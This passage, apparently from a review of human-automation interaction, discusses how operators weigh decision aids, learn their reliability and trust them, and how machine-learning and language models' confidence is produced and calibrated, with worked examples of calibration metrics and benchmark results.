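Correlated errors can't explain the results of the image task. Bartlett and McCarley generated the aid's readings at random for each image, independently of what the participant saw, so the independence formula was a fair standard. In real work, where the operator and the aid often rely on the same poor data, that standard would be too high, and part of an apparent shortfall might not be the operator's mistake. But correlated errors also reduce the benefit of overruling a more accurate aid, so they don't justify the habit of doing so.

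Misplaced self-confidence is a more obvious possible cause of poor advice use. In the first experiment by Zonca and colleagues, participants' average confidence was 69% although only 46% of their first answers were correct, and more overconfident people made poorer use of advice. In the second experiment, 43 new participants saw their own accuracy and the adviser's before each set of trials, together with the average confidence of both and a graph of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Overconfidence fell but didn't disappear, with an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 47%. Participants had a better idea of who was more accurate but didn't act on it much more. They still moved only 35% of the way towards the adviser, and overall they weighted advice no better than those in the first experiment.

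Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, also doubt that overconfidence is the main cause. They tested the theory that people follow an aid when they trust it more than themselves. Eighty students sorted good products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen, first alone and then with an aid that was right 90% or 70% of the time. Alone, the students had a d′ of about 1.8, between the two aids' values of 2.6 and 1.05. Students who trusted the aid more after training relied on it more and performed better with it. Their self-confidence, rated after working alone, predicted neither their use of the aid nor their performance. Each rating was a single question with five possible answers, so the study could have missed a weak effect.

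Wiczorek and Meyer propose that people treat the task as teamwork, so someone with a good aid still wants to contribute, and someone with a poor one feels they ought to use it a little. This would explain why people give good aids too little weight and poor ones too much, but the experiment didn't test the explanation directly.

Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants ignored the aid's numbers to save effort. This is plausible, because participants had to read and remember the numbers for each image. But it doesn't explain why they overruled the aid so often, since copying its answer would have been easier and more accurate. The score in the third experiment made no clear difference, although participants competed only for points, and money might have had a stronger effect.

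Another possible cause is that operators can't reliably tell when their own judgement is good. To overrule the aid at the right times, an operator has to know which of their answers rest on strong evidence. In the dot experiments, the correlation between participants' confidence and their accuracy averaged only about 0.23, and people with a weaker correlation made worse use of advice. Their less informative confidence doesn't fully explain this, because the Bayesian model already allowed for how informative each person's confidence was. These people also responded less to the adviser's confidence.

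The best-supported and most general explanation is that people adjust too little to any information about how much weight a source deserves. Bartlett and McCarley note that people also shift their cutoffs too little when base rates or payoffs change, so the tendency isn't limited to working with automation. Automation may still make it worse. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid were much less efficient than people working in pairs.

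### Feedback and consistency

Of the remedies researchers have tested, feedback has most clearly succeeded. Wiczorek and Meyer gave all their students feedback during training, then continued it for only half of them. The table shows how far each group shifted its cutoff after the aid's two possible reports, along with the ideal shift calculated from the formula above.

| Aid and group | Shift after "sort out" | Shift after "pass" | Ideal shift | d′ with the aid |
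|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% aid, feedback | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% aid, no feedback | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 70% aid, feedback | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 70% aid, no feedback | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

With the better aid, feedback brought the average shift close to the ideal and raised d′ significantly. With the weaker aid, feedback made no difference to performance, and students did worse than when they worked alone. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students should have ignored the weaker aid. But if its errors were independent of the students' own, giving it a little weight should have raised their d′ from 1.8 to about 2.0.

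Both groups with feedback performed worse than their average shifts would predict. Students with the better aid reached a d′ of 2.5, whereas ideal shifts would have given about 2.8 if errors were independent. The average shift can be close to ideal even when some people shift far too much and others far too little, and the shifts did vary widely between students. It can also be close to ideal when people defer in one case and resist in the next for no good reason, as in the mixture that Tikhomirov and colleagues found. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the 200 trials with the aid came at the end of the session.

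Feedback doesn't guarantee good use of an aid. Participants in the image task received feedback after every answer and still shifted only half as far as they should have. Practice can help. Schuler and Yang followed 41 people who used a threat detector while tracking a target. Over the session, participants depended on the detector more and scored higher, and many settled on a strategy of extreme use. In experiments by Zonca and colleagues, telling participants their own accuracy and the adviser's brought them slightly closer to the ideal, but only when the adviser was more confident than they were.

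### Whether a more informative signal can help

The operator with a d′ of 1.5 would be correct 93.5% of the time with perfect use of a yes-or-no report from the 93% aid, and 95% with perfect use of a graded reading. The graded reading therefore adds at most about one and a half percentage points. An operator who shifts the cutoff only half as far as is ideal loses more than two points with the yes-or-no report alone, so correcting that habit would improve accuracy more than adding the graded reading.

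Graded signals have nevertheless improved decisions in other experiments. In the simulated chemical plant, students who couldn't check the containers had no evidence of their own to combine with the alarm, so they only had to choose a response to each alarm level. In Spain and Bliss's radar task, students saw the images and still responded to the aid's ratings, though less than they should have. But that aid gave only a probability, with no separate yes-or-no answer that students could follow instead. Operators seem to use a likelihood signal better when it is the main thing they have to act on than when it qualifies an answer they already have.

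Wiczorek and Meyer propose that a system could act alone when it is certain and otherwise involve the operator. With the aid from the image task, the system would decide the 86% of cases with ratings of at least 0.5 and be right in about 97% of them. The operator would judge the rest alone. Together they would be right about 95% of the time, and the operator would not have to weigh the aid's judgement against their own. This calculation assumes that the operator is as accurate on the doubtful cases as on any others. The experiment was designed to make that true, but it may not be true in real work.

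## Stated reliability and experienced reliability

Operators can learn how reliable an aid is from a figure given by a trainer or a display, and from seeing how often the aid is right. At first, they have only the stated figure. As they use the aid, their experience may confirm the figure, correct it, or lead them to replace it with a less accurate one.

### What 20 cases can show

Suppose that nobody has told an operator how reliable a new aid is, and that it is right either 90% or 75% of the time. After each case, the operator learns whether the aid was right. If r is the aid's reliability, the chance of seeing k errors in 20 cases is

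P(k errors) = [20! / (k! × (20 − k)!)] × (1 − r)^k × r^(20 − k)

| Errors in 20 cases | 90% aid | 75% aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 68% | 9% |
| 3 | 19% | 13% |
| 4 | 9% | 19% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 59% |

The operator's best guess is that the aid is 90% reliable if it makes three or fewer errors, and 75% reliable if it makes four or more. An operator who follows this rule will mistake a 75% aid for a 90% aid 23% of the time and make the opposite mistake 13% of the time. After 100 cases, the chance of each mistake is about 2%.

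Real operators have a harder task, because they don't know that there are only two possibilities and may not remember every case. Someone who has seen 17 correct answers in 20 can conclude only that the aid's reliability probably lies between 64% and 95% (the 95% confidence interval). Learning the predictive value of alerts takes even longer, because only cases that trigger an alert count towards it. With the airport scanner described earlier, the officer would have to screen about 340 bags to hear 20 alarms.

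Operators may never see a rare failure. If an aid fails once in 1,000 cases, an operator has a 61% chance of seeing no failure in the first 500. Seeing no failures in 500 cases is also consistent with a failure rate six times as high. Operators never learn of some errors that do occur. An officer who lets a bag through because the scanner gave no alarm doesn't usually find out that it held a threat, so the scanner seems more reliable than it is.

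The best reason to state a reliability figure is that a manufacturer can test an aid on far more cases than an operator will see in the first weeks of use. Suppose a stated 90% comes from 1,000 tests, and the aid then makes five errors in the operator's first 20 cases. Pooling the two records gives 915 correct answers in 1,020, or 89.7%, so the operator should hardly change the estimate. But if the operator's conditions differ from those of the tests, recent experience deserves much more weight.

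Small changes are also hard to notice. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches. Participants trained with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time, then completed 100 more cases in which its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. They pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

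Under the fitted model, a typical participant had about a 14% chance of reporting a 10-point drop within 20 cases and more than a 90% chance within 100. But false reports also accumulated, and by the end the chance of reporting a decline that hadn't happened was 31% with the 75% aid and 9% with the 90% aid. Participants were watching for a decline, but operators with other work to do might not be.

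### How estimates follow the record

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) examines how people revise their estimates of an automated aid's reliability from case to case. It uses data from 240 students who classified ships with an aid's help. After each ship, students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right about the next one. In most groups, the aid's reliability changed without warning. Average estimates moved towards the true value but never fully caught up with it.

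Strickland and colleagues compared several models of this learning. One of the simplest, the delta rule, moves the estimate part of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The model that fitted best in seven of the eight groups has two such estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. It uses the slow one unless they differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed.

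Under the delta rule, experience can gradually replace a stated figure. At a slow learning rate of 0.03, which is typical of the fitted values, the starting estimate accounts for 54% of the current one after 20 cases and 5% after 100. A stated figure therefore matters most early on, when experience is least informative.

The fast estimate shows how a few errors can outweigh a stated average. If an operator starts at 90%, with the average values fitted to one group (a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 31 percentage points), one error lowers the operator's estimate to 87%. A second error in a row pushes the gap between the fast and slow estimates past the threshold, and the operator's estimate falls to 38%. One correct answer then brings it back to 85%. Individuals differed widely, however. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, the two versions of the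 delta rule together best described only 26% to 61%, depending on the group.

In one of the three experiments, the researchers first told students that the aid had been right 90% of the time. The fitted starting estimates in those groups averaged 77% to 84%, versus 58% to 78% in groups given no figure. The students seem to have used the figure but discounted it from the start, although this evidence is weak because it compares separate experiments.

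### Drops after failures and gains after successes

Trust ratings also change from case to case. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 75 people a long series of pictures and then tested their memory with 40 pairs. For each pair, participants chose the picture they remembered, saw an aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

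| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. An unbiased learner could show the same pattern, though researchers often call it a negativity bias. Errors by a mostly reliable aid are more surprising than its successes, so they should have more effect. Under the delta rule with learning rate α, someone who thinks an aid is right 75% of the time raises that estimate by 0.25α after a success and lowers it by 0.75α after a failure, also a ratio of three to one.

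The effect of advice on trust also depended on the participant's own ability. Correct advice raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). Wrong advice appeared to lower trust more when the first answer had been right (5.0 points) than when it had been wrong (4.2), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

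Trust also fell further when participants gave up a right answer for the aid's wrong one than when they kept their right answer (5.0 points against 3.7). The advice was equally wrong in both cases, so Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out. But participants who gave up a right answer had probably trusted the aid more at that moment, so their trust had further to fall.

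After 40 pairs, these small changes had brought average trust to 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. Group averages therefore reflected reliability quite well, even without a stated figure. Individual ratings varied much more, with a standard deviation of 26 points for the 70% aid, which means many participants could not have said which aid they had.

### Recovery after a poor start

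Trust in an aid that starts out unreliable can stay low even after the aid improves. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to judge the main colour of 300 images, with advice from an aid whose reliability changed every 50 images. Reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for 45. In a second experiment with 49 more people, it started at 70%, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there.

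Trust fell after a delay in the group whose aid deteriorated. It also fell steadily in the group whose aid improved from 50% reliability, and it didn't recover even when the aid was always right. In the group whose aid started at 70%, trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using an aid only once it is reasonably reliable.

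The participants had little chance to notice the improvement, however. They received no feedback, and the images were 51% one colour and 49% the other, so it was hard to judge by eye whether the aid was right. In the first block, trust was lower in the group with the 70% aid than in the group with the 50% aid. Trust may therefore have failed to recover as much because participants couldn't see the improvement as because they wouldn't forgive a bad start. Announcing the new reliability at each step would separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include a group that was told.

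### Incorrect reliability information

If experience soon replaces a stated figure, a wrong figure should do little lasting harm. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) tested this in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* with an aid that was right 75% of the time. They told each participant that it was right 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Participants then used the aid while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four days in another.

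Participants initially expected the aid to be as reliable as they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of those told 90% no longer differed from the aid's true reliability, but those told 60% still underestimated it at the end of both experiments.

Surprise alone doesn't explain this difference, because the two false figures were equally far from the truth and the delta rule would correct them at the same speed. The results are therefore better evidence of a real bias towards failures than the three-to-one ratio is. Another possible explanation is that people tend to underestimate imperfect automation anyway, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes of earlier research. That would help to correct a figure that is too high and to preserve one that is too low.

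The false figures had little effect on how much the groups used the aid, and use generally stayed the same or increased with practice. A manufacturer who cautiously understates reliability may therefore give operators a lasting low opinion of the aid without changing how they use it.

### Error counts after 200 trials

Telling people how many errors an aid has made can change their opinion of it even after long experience with it. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of military terrain. According to Du and colleagues, half of the participants learned their aid's error count after 200 slides. All participants then rated the aid and chose whether to rely on it for ten slides picked at random from those they had already seen. Those who had learned the error count rated the aid more favourably.

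Their choices were harder to change. In a 1999 account of what appears to be the same research, each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second, and students gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. They chose whether to be paid for the aid's decisions or their own on the ten slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own.

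The small stakes may explain part of this. If a student had made 60 errors in 200 slides and the aid 30, choosing the aid would have earned only 75 cents more on average. The students' written explanations suggest other motives. In one experiment, nearly a quarter said they trusted the aid less than themselves, and some felt they ought to be paid for their own work. An error count can correct a belief about the aid but has little effect on someone who thinks using the aid would be unfair.

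High expectations may also make errors more damaging. Before starting, students predicted that an automated aid would make about 14 errors in 200 slides and a human helper about 46. Dzindolet and Pierce's group suggest that people have a "perfect automation" schema, meaning that they expect automation to be almost faultless and judge it harshly when it isn't. This would explain why students in the 2002 experiments rated automated aids above human ones but were more likely to disuse them. But the researchers inferred the schema from this mismatch, so they can't also use the mismatch to test it.

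Giving operators a reliability figure at the start could correct such expectations before the first error. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes earlier work in which operators without reliability information formed unrealistic expectations, while informed operators trusted and relied on the system more appropriately. Repeating the information may also help. Dzindolet and colleagues report that disuse fell in a later experiment when students received feedback on the aid's superior performance after every slide, at the end, or both.

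### Stated and observed accuracy in AI advice

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied both the accuracy people were told a model had achieved on test data and the accuracy they then observed. They measured trust by ratings and by how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy depended on observed accuracy.

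Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. Confidence affected how accurate people believed the model to be, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on their trust ratings and willingness to follow the model, especially once they had seen it perform. Giving confidence less weight would be sensible if it were badly calibrated, but if it were well calibrated, people would be underusing information about individual predictions.

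After an AI makes errors, people's reliance on it may change less than their trust ratings. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, trust ratings fell modestly, and reliance on the advice fell even less.

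### The weak link between trust and dependence

A meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), found a similar gap in research on automation more broadly. Across the studies, people who reported more trust were not significantly more likely to depend on the automation. When experimenters varied reliability, the effect on trust was more than twice as large as the effect on dependence.

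The weak link between trust and dependence has several possible explanations. People use rating scales differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 85. Difficult problems can also push trust and dependence in opposite directions, because operators need more help with them but also see the aid make more errors. In an experiment by Pharmer and colleagues on steering ships away from collisions, people followed the aid less on harder problems. Pharmer and colleagues attribute this to the aid's errors and the resulting loss of trust, but the correlation between trust and compliance was fairly low.

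The link could be weak even if every operator were rational. In the earlier example, airport officers should answer any alarm that has more than a 10% chance of being real. An officer who thinks the chance is 30% and one who thinks it is 90% should therefore both answer it, although they would give very different trust ratings. A change in trust affects such decisions only if it crosses the threshold for acting.

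Researchers who measure only trust ratings can therefore conclude that a display changed behaviour when it didn't, or miss a real change, as they would have in Du and colleagues' drone task. An effect on dependence is also harder to detect. If it is half as large as the effect on trust, finding it takes about four times as many participants.

The same caution applies to the experiments on how trust changes. In the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%, accuracy rose with the aid's reliability while trust fell, so participants were apparently still using advice they said they trusted less. The three-to-one ratio between failures and successes also describes ratings, so it can't be used to predict how many errors an operator will accept before ignoring the aid.

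## Confidence from machine-learning and language models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided how often the aid would be right, so they could show participants an accurate figure. Nobody sets the accuracy of an AI system in everyday use, so its confidence is an estimate, usually produced by the system itself, and can be wrong. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* (Marusich, Files and colleagues) points out that confidence displays help only if accurate measures of confidence exist and people can use them.

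### Where the figure comes from

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as "cat" and "dog". It gives each category a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion, called softmax, is

p(category) = e^(score for that category) / sum of e^(score) over all categories

An image classifier that scores a photograph 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" converts those scores to 95% confidence in "cat". These percentages are often too high, and developers can lower them with temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number, T, before the conversion. They choose the T that makes the percentages best fit the results on cases they kept out of training. With a T of 2, the classifier still labels the photograph "cat", but its confidence falls to 82%.

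Developers can also estimate confidence by measuring how well several predictions agree. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) names two common methods. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off. In both, a wider spread of predictions indicates greater uncertainty. With a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, a developer can ask the same question ten times. If eight of the answers mean the same thing, the confidence is 80%. This takes ten times as much computing as asking once, and agreement doesn't guarantee truth, because a model that has learned a false date may repeat it all ten times.

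Language models also calculate a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) they write. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so an answer of ten tokens at 95% each has a probability of only about 60%. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes this penalty for length. But token probabilities depend on the wording as well as the facts. If a model is equally likely to answer "Rome" or "The capital is Rome", each answer has a probability of about half, although both state the same fact. Many commercial services don't give users access to token probabilities.

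The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any language model and needs only one answer. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that it matters when the model states its confidence. A model that does so before working through a problem can use only the question, whereas one that does so afterwards can also use its reasoning and answer.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a percentage stated by a model is just more generated text, and that models learn from their training data how people express confidence, not how often those people are right. This is a good reason to test stated confidence before relying on it. But text can still carry accurate probabilities, and the tests described below found that some models' figures are quite informative.

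### Measuring calibration

To test calibration, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 200 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

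ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The ECE here is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5, or 7.5 points. The model's average confidence is 83.5% and its accuracy is 78%, so it is overconfident by 5.5 points overall. The ECE is larger because it averages the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so the underconfidence in the last group doesn't offset the overconfidence in the others.

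The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. Putting all 200 answers in one group would reduce it to 5.5 points. Small groups also produce gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. If a model is right 60% of the time overall, its accuracy would differ from 60% by five points or more in over half of all samples of 40 answers.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence figures don't separate right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't separate right answers from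 wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score combines calibration and separation, so a weakness in one can hide a strength in the other. The next table compares the model above with two others that are also right 78% of the time.

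| Confidence stated | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 80% or 60%, as above | 7.5 points | 0.62 | 0.172 |
| 78% for every answer | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.172 |
| 99% for right answers, 90% for wrong ones | 20.6 points | 1.00 | 0.178 |

The models have almost equal Brier scores but would be very different to work with. The second model's confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. The third has by far the worst calibration, but an operator who noticed the pattern could catch every error. Its calibration would also be easy to fix by relabelling its two confidence levels as 100% and 0%. Relabelling the first model's three levels as 85%, 75% and 65% would reduce its ECE to zero but wouldn't improve its AUROC, because its answers would stay in the same order.

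### Unfamiliar inputs

A calibration test checks a classifier's confidence only on the kinds of cases the test includes. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, explain that traditional classifiers work as if their training examples covered every category they will be given. A classifier trained on cats and dogs has to divide 100% between those two labels even when the picture shows a squirrel. If the squirrel scores 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", the classifier labels it a cat with 95% confidence, just as it would a real cat with the same scores. The percentage compares the labels and doesn't measure how well any of them fits.

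Some newer classifiers check for inputs unlike their training data and lower their confidence when they find one. This could be particularly useful to operators, who should do better than the classifier on such inputs. For example, a person can recognise a squirrel at a glance even if the classifier was never trained on squirrels.

Calibration can also fail when every individual input looks familiar. Suppose a threat detector is well calibrated where 30% of images contain a threat, and it gives one image an 80% chance of containing one. At a site where only 5% of images contain a threat, Bayes' rule reduces that chance to 33%, but the detector would still display 80% unless someone adjusted it for the new base rate. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites earlier research that found language models' estimates of their own accuracy also get worse on inputs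 that differ from those they were developed on.

### How well language models state their confidence

Work from 2023 found that language models' stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve as models became more capable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models were still overconfident on average, with stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. On easy sets, such as science trivia, most models were underconfident.

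People are also too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. A loose link between confidence and accuracy is enough to explain this, because confidence then changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. The confidence figure shown to operators is therefore most inflated on hard cases, where they most need a warning.

Michael and colleagues also designed a test in which they could calculate the true probability of every answer. They gave a model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to predict the person's age at death and estimate the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They compared these estimates with US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' estimates averaged 34%, while the true probability was about 10%.

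Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. On the lifespan test, the reasoning models scored 54% on average and the chat models 53%, but the reasoning models were better at judging how accurate their guesses were. Their average confidence was 54%, compared with 67% for the chat models, and their average ECE was 4 points, compared with 15.

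ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, the newest from early 2026. The 200 multiple-choice questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed every answer and stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than this. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

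Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 83%. If it had stated 83% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence did distinguish better answers from worse ones. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, which would give a score of 0.21 with constant confidence. The volunteer actually scored 0.105, so their confidence distinguished better answers from worse ones much more effectively than the model's did, although the two Brier scores look equal. The comparison includes only one person, and the four types of question made it fairly easy to tell a guess from a calculation.

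Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models tested, had the worst score, 0.367. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. All the models in both studies now have successors, so the results are better evidence that stated confidence varies widely between models than of how any current model would perform.

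### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from October 2026, measures how often models do so when they don't have the right answer. The testing firm calls its measure the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

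Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in autumn 2026, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the test's earlier version, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Even so, models have changed a great deal in a year. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for that model, and only four of the 40 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones.

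The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model gets right, so a rate of 51% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. The chance that a given answer is wrong is a separate figure, just as an alarm's predictive value differs from the detector's false alarm rate.

Other results on the same page allow an estimate of that chance. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. About 24% of the answers that Fable 5.1 gave were therefore wrong, compared with 7% for Carbon. A reader could trust Carbon's answers more, even though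 it answered fewer questions correctly.

These tests measure how willing a model is to abstain, which is different from calibration. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but be useless. A model that answered every question would have a rate of 100%, even if it gave an accurate probability with each answer so that readers knew how much to trust it.

Abstention works like an alarm threshold, so a lower hallucination rate, like a change in a detector's hit rate, can have two causes. The model may have become better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, or its developer may have made it more cautious, so that it also withholds some right answers. The best threshold also depends on how much errors would harm the user. The net score rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, which is too low a threshold for a user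 who has much more to lose from a wrong answer than to gain from a right one. Users can each apply their own threshold if the model states a probability instead of abstaining at the same threshold for everyone.

### When confidence is misleading

Operators do worse with an aid that is confidently wrong. Harris and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people corrected a classifier's labels. Participants performed better and decided faster with classifiers that were less confident when likely to err than with classifiers that were always confident. They performed worst with models that had low accuracy and high confidence, and novices rated these models the least trustworthy.

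Harris and colleagues gave 130 people sets of 15 pictures that a model had labelled "cat" or "dog". A green border meant confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow border meant lower confidence. Each set contained five errors, all with yellow borders, and participants had 18 seconds to correct them. The errors were mislabelled cats and dogs for one group, and animals the model had not been trained to classify, such as squirrels, for the other.

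Participants in the squirrel group rated the model as easier to understand and corrected errors faster, but they corrected fewer of them. Ratings of the model's performance and willingness to rely on it didn't differ significantly between the groups. The lower number of corrections is surprising, since a squirrel labelled "cat" is an obvious mistake. The task may have contributed, because these participants had to choose "other" from a menu, while the first group only had to swap one familiar label for the other. The yellow borders marked every error in both groups, so the experiment can't show how people respond when a model mislabels a squirrel with high confidence.

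*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied language models' confidence in two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. The systems used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For some questions, a team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two AI teammates before giving a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence.

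When the players and the AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was little better than chance at showing who was right. The confidence figure could have changed a team's answer only in these cases. Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones across all questions can still fail to do so when players and the AI disagree, because those cases exclude the easy questions on which everyone agrees. Confidence is also hard to compare between systems, since 93% from one may correspond to a lower accuracy than 87% from another.

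Agreement with an AI also misled teams. When one AI teammate repeated the players' own wrong answer, teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer 64.5% of the time. Teams did better when they could judge an AI by its record. In another part of the game, AI teammates answered on their own unless the players muted them. Players muted an AI less when its recent answers had been accurate, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on throughout.

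### Words and ranges

Language models often express doubt in words. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on a model's wrong answers when the answers began with "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal expression of uncertainty had less effect. Two phrases that convey similar doubt can therefore change behaviour by different amounts, and readers can't tell from either one whether the chance of an error is 20% or 60%.

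Uncertainty estimates have to be easy to read as well as accurate. Rollwagen and colleagues tested forecasts of staffing needs with 16 hospital nurses and shift planners. A line showed the most likely value for each day, and a shaded band around it showed the range of other plausible values. A help button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. When asked which days had the most uncertain forecast of staff absences, participants found only 44% of them on average, compared with 94% of the days on which the staffing plan needed a change.

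Participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale when the band was visible, but their answers to ordinary questions about the forecast were not significantly better or worse. Lower confidence can be a sensible response to an uncertain forecast, but participants often couldn't tell which days were uncertain, so the band seems to have made them doubt the forecast in general.

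When participants could also compare last month's forecasts with what had actually happened, they found significantly more of the days with uncertain absence forecasts (75%), but appeared to do worse at finding the days when the forecast of care demand was most certain (28% compared with 41%). Counts may be easier to understand than ranges. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a skin cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues (2024), in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when its uncertainty was shown as a frequency.

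### Uncertainty for words, steps or whole answers

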